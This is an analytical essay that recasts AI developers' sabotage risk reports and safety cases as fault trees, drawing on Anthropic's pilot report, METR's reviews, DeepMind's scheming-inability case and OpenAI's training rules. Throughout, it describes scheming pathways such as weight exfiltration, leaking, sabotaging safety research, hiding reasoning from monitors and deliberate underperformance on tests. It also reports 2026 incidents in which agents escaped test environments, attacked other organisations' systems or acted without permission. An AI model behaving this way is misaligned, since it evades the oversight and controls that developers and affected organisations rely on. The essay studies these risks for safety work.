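Some of this evidence is thin. In one test, the model discovered apparent wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and had a chance to leak it. It leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run 10 times. If all 110 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its chance of leaking would be about 2.7%. If the ten runs of each scenario count as only one trial, the bound is about 24%. Anthropic doesn't claim more than this evidence supports, and says its methods are far from ruling out rare leaks.

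### Redrawing the report as a fault tree

With the pathways under an OR gate, part of the tree might look like this:

- **Sabotage by the model sets up a later catastrophe** (top event), through an OR gate:
  - The model does poor work on safety research, through an AND gate:
    - G: It has a stable harmful goal
    - H: Its written reasoning doesn't give it away
    - Staff rely on its work enough for this to matter
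  - The model copies its weights out and runs elsewhere, through an AND gate:
    - G or L: It has a stable harmful goal, or an unusual situation makes it misbehave once
    - H: Its written reasoning doesn't give it away
    - It can carry out a long and complex plan
    - Security measures don't stop it
  - The model leaks confidential information, through an AND gate:
    - G or L: It has a stable harmful goal, or an unusual situation makes it misbehave once
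    - Security measures and staff don't stop it
  - Six other pathways

The analyst has to separate G from L because some pathways require constant misbehaviour and others only a single lapse. Anthropic's ratings reflect this difference. It rates the model's lack of harmful goals as strong protection against poor work on research, poisoned training data and manipulation of governments, which would all take repeated effort, but as only moderate protection against the other six pathways. One of those six, an unmonitored copy of the model, would also have to keep misbehaving, but a single lapse might start the copy with instructions to do so.

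The leak pathway requires the fewest failures, and Anthropic says it is the least well-mitigated. On this point, the tree would only have confirmed what the company had already concluded in prose.

Several assumptions recur across the nine pathways:

| Assumption | Pathways where Anthropic relies on it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no stable harmful goals | All nine | Rare lapses remain possible |
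| The model's written reasoning would often reveal sabotage | Seven (all except poisoned data and leaks) | The model may not write down simple reasoning |
| Security measures would stop or expose it | Four (code weaknesses, leaks, copied weights, unmonitored copies) | Anthropic rates them as weak against leaks and unmonitored copies |
| The model lacks the necessary skill | Four directly (poor research work, leaks, copied weights, unmonitored copies), others through monitoring | Later models are more capable |
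| People use the model only in limited ways | Three (poor research work, other developers, governments) | Anthropic expects its own dependence on AI to grow |

These shared assumptions affect the total less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that G has a probability of 1% and that a model with a harmful goal would succeed at each pathway 10% of the time, independently. Treating the nine pathways as separate gives a total of about 0.9%. The correct figure is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9⁹), or about 0.6%, because all nine depend on the same goal. But if the model does have such a goal, the risk is about 61%, so nine unlikely pathways are less reassuring when the same evidence makes them all look unlikely.

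The pathways are also less separate than they look in a list. A weakness in the code does no harm until a later model uses it, perhaps to copy out its own weights. An unmonitored copy of the model would matter mainly because it could commit other kinds of sabotage. Anthropic explains both connections in the text, but its summary table gives each pathway a separate row. A fault tree would show the weakness in the later model's branches, as one cause of a security failure.

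Anthropic found one important shared event without using a tree. Bowman says that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, turned out to matter in two or three pathways. Staff noticed it because they had to work out in detail what would happen in each case, and a quickly drawn tree might have missed it. But once a developer has found such a problem, it can name the event in a tree, and software can list every pathway that depends on it.

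### What METR found

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and answered its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk is low and accepts Anthropic's conclusion on each of the nine pathways. An earlier version of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections. After Anthropic revised its report, 3 significant and 9 minor objections remained.

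METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might have misaligned thoughts so simple that it didn't need to write them down. METR considered this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage by a model this limited, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring and about the model's intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, and says it has moved away from this practice with newer models.

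A fault tree would represent only one of the two problems that hidden reasoning creates. If the model sabotages research without writing down its intentions, monitors that read its reasoning will miss the sabotage, so hidden reasoning is a cause of H and can be shown in the tree. Hidden reasoning could also have made the model look harmless during the audit, which is a reason to distrust the estimate of G. The argument alongside the tree should include that reason. The tree alone would show that seven pathways rely on readable reasoning, but not that hidden reasoning also undermines the evidence about goals, on which all nine pathways rely.

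METR also found it unclear which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. A fault tree would partly help, because the developer could, for example, assume that the model has a harmful goal and see which pathways still have a working safeguard. But METR also wanted to know which of the three reasons for believing the model can't hide its reasoning mattered most. All three are evidence about the same basic event, H, and a tree doesn't show how much each piece of evidence contributes to the estimate for that event.

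Most of METR's smaller objections were also about evidence. Anthropic had said the model was easy to trick with malicious instructions, and took this as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work. METR thought this was very weak evidence. It also disagreed that a misaligned model would have little reason to hide its abilities, because the model might be waiting for a better opportunity. A fault tree would not have settled either dispute.

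Anthropic has since committed to similar reports for every model that advances the frontier. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and sent the company more than two dozen questions. METR also returned to one section of a broader document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

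METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies instead of single models. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. A fault tree for a whole company could show whether several models depend on the same monitoring and the same security team, which a tree for one model tends to leave out.

### Google DeepMind's claim of inability

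Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two parts of this case before criticising them. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) to cause such harm. The company supports this with earlier papers and its own analysis of threats. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, which the company supports with tests on proxy tasks. The safety case gives no figures for the remaining risk.

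Someone who converted this argument into a fault tree would get a single AND gate:

- **The model causes severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims**, through an AND gate:
  - It has the stealth of a highly skilled human
  - It has basic situational awareness

Evidence against either ability is enough to rule out the tree's top event, but this relies on the argument's assumption that severe harm requires both.

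Barrett and colleagues tested that assumption by looking for severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases a harmful change got past ordinary checks into an important system without anyone hiding it.

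The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was too small to qualify, but the CrowdStrike outage caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both were accidents, and they don't show that a misaligned model could find and use such an opportunity. But the CrowdStrike outage does refute a premise that DeepMind's argument relied on, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

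An analyst who started from severe harm instead of from the argument might have drawn a second branch:

- **The model causes severe harm**, through an OR gate:
  - It pursues its own aims covertly over a long period, through an AND gate:
    - It has the stealth of a highly skilled human
    - It has basic situational awareness
  - It makes one very harmful change, through an AND gate:
    - It has access to a critical system
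    - It makes the change, deliberately or by mistake
    - Ordinary checks let the change through

The tests of stealth and situational awareness provide little evidence about the second branch. DeepMind could reply that mistakes were outside the scope of its case, but the reviewers couldn't tell from the document whether they were.

### Which gaps would a tree have exposed?

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the review's co-authors, developed with John Rushby. It divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers search for defeaters, check the theories behind each step and build counter-cases against the important claims. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

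A fault tree would have brought out some of the gaps they found:

| Gap | Would a fault tree have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Yes, because nobody can estimate the probability of an undefined top event |
| It isn't clear whether the system includes tools, memory and safeguards | Probably, because the analyst has to decide whose failures to include |
| The case doesn't specify how human oversight works | Probably, because its failure would need a definition |
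| The case doesn't state what would make it invalid | Partly, because a tree needs a deployment window but not a list of conditions that would end it early |
| Severe harm may not require stealth | Only if the analyst starts from the harm and not from the argument |
| The model may have underperformed deliberately in tests | No, because this is a doubt about the estimates |
| The case lacks evidence about the company's processes and organisation | Mostly no |

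The system's boundary matters a great deal here because the case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Search. The model would be far more likely to have access to critical systems in a company-wide deployment than in a small research team.

The reviewers also criticised the case for arguing that the model lacks one ability or the other, because their rules for claims and evidence discourage "or" claims. A fault tree would represent this argument with an ordinary AND gate, because the failure requires both abilities. The more serious problem is that a model could seem to lack both abilities by deliberately underperforming.

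Barrett and colleagues also asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim it supports were true than if that claim were false. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed. They judged the support weak for the claim that matters, which is that the model lacks the two abilities in real use. They reported these judgements in words rather than numbers because they thought numbers would be too subjective and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did this work found the exercise useful but not its results. A fault tree with probabilities would have required the kind of numbers Barrett and colleagues declined to give.

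The reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, and applied the standards for a real deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case for one. They praised the case for its clear structure and open evaluations, and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. They had little contact with DeepMind, and say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the company's model of the system and its full analysis of risk pathways before doing more work. A fault tree would have supplied part of that analysis.

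### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI's interest in safety cases grew after July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", but the company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

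The guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. They don't apply to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A fault tree for a training run would put the failures of all three under an AND gate, as long as each protection could prevent the harm without the others. Protections that have little in common are more likely to meet that condition. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI removed some shared services that could have been vulnerable after the July incident, so it was already addressing shared causes of failure, though not necessarily by drawing them in a fault tree.

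*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review each safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they have to be ready to pause all the affected training.

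Training would also stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. A fault tree would show the value of this rule, which makes a missed alert delay training rather than cause harm. A tree would suit the dissent even better, since the dissenter could draw it without consulting the training team's argument.

The dissenter has to feel free to add unwelcome branches. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on scheming. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns. The researchers warned that staff might now be less willing to speak openly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors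 at the time.

OpenAI said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection whose importance changes between research, internal use and public release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It says the July incident showed that it shouldn't depend on containment alone. At each stage, it now asks whether the combined protections are sufficient, which is a question about the whole AND gate.

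The newest proposal extends the idea to other companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, says developers would have to show that their safeguards work before they take AI beyond agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't said where the limit would be or how a developer would pass, so failure is undefined and a developer has no top event to analyse.

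### Had anybody listed the 2026 incidents?

Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested whether developers' lists of pathways were complete. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from their test environments and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

None of Anthropic's nine pathways describes an agent that attacks an unrelated organisation during a test. The closest are a model copying its weights to an outside server and a model running an unmonitored copy of itself. However, Anthropic's list was about catastrophes, and the incidents weren't catastrophic. Anthropic also didn't claim that the list was complete, only that the same evidence would largely address any other serious sabotage pathway. That may have been true of Opus 4, but part of the evidence was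 the model's unreliability at long tasks, and Anthropic said in the same report that it would need much stronger safeguards for near-future models.

A footnote in the report describes a situation closer to what happened. Anthropic thought that small-scale use of a new model before its assessment was complete would be acceptable, provided that people directly supervised anything it could do in the real world. The incidents occurred at this early stage. A tree that began with deployment would have omitted this stage, the weakness that Feakins and colleagues had criticised. A tree that included testing would have "nobody directly supervises a test agent that can reach the real world" as a basic event with its own probability.

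OpenAI had listed a relevant risk in general terms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight. But as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, the July incident depended on decisions about testing an unreleased model, such as whether and how to supervise it. Clymer and colleagues had mentioned in 2024 that many AI systems might launch cyberattacks at once, but they described this as a danger of deployment.

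Whether the list included the incidents therefore depends on how broadly one reads it. "Loss of control" covers almost anything a misaligned model might do, which makes it hard to prepare for. A stricter test requires an event specific enough for someone to estimate its probability and assign a safeguard to it, and none of Anthropic's nine pathways describes the summer's incidents that specifically. A fault tree would have encouraged Anthropic to be more specific, but the company would still have had to think of tests as a source of danger. Developers should now add a branch for tests, and count the incidents as evidence when they choose a probability for "other causes".

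In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries about any safety case that depends on enumerating risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. Counting these attempts would be useful for event trees, because attempts are the initiating events, and a developer that records only successful attempts can't tell how often its safeguards have to work.

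### Do safety cases distort judgement?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases more generally. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they damage people's judgement of the risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think he is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. But they are explaining how a safety case should work, and Greenblatt is worried about how developers under commercial pressure will use one.

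Anthropic's experience supports both sides. The company abandoned the argument it had planned when the evidence didn't fit, and Bowman says the project clarified which safety work to do next. Anthropic also called the document a "risk report", partly because "safety case" implies a level of rigour that AI developers haven't reached. A team that sets out to describe a risk may find it easier to report bad news than one that sets out to prove safety. However, Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and the report only in October, too late for an unfavourable conclusion to affect the original release. The report also had no formal role in the company's scaling policy.

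OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits Greenblatt's view better. In the *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, the company's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and was more likely to go ahead without permission. Ordinary test results seem to have been enough to stop the release. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. Better documents alone wouldn't solve that problem.

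Fault trees make it harder for a developer to gather only favorable evidence, but they may bias the analysis in another way. If the tree includes probabilities, a team that needs the overall probability of failure to be below 0.001 could adjust many estimates to get there. Anthropic declines to give a number, which makes its conclusion vague but also leaves no figure to adjust. A developer could get most of the benefit from a tree without numbers, which would still show the gates, the cut sets and the shared events.

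### What prose does better

A fault tree has one top event and treats everything that causes it the same, however severe the harm. Anthropic thought a leak was the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident, but that it would contribute much less to a catastrophe than more direct sabotage would. Once it took severity into account, it was not confident in any ranking of the nine pathways. It could explain this in a few sentences of prose, but to show it with trees it would need a separate top event for each level of harm, or an event tree that followed each pathway to its consequences.

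Prose is also better for stating when an argument would no longer hold. Anthropic lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its report, such as a model whose reasoning improves by about three months' worth of progress, or a risky use in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. A fault tree can give a basic event a definition and a probability, but it has no place for the conditions under which readers should stop trusting that probability.

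The drawback of prose is its length. Anthropic's report took about six months, required information from hundreds of people and runs to about 60 pages. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* praises it as very thorough but calls it "long and dry". A reader who wants to know which pathways depend on readable reasoning has to go through all nine and list the ones that do. A one-page tree without numbers would show those pathways at once, and each event could refer to the pages that discuss it.

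The difference matters more when models change quickly. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Even the relatively small review of DeepMind's case took about four months of one person's work. Mediafax reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If Anthropic found the same in one of its own models, it would have to reconsider seven of the nine pathways and could use the tree to identify them.
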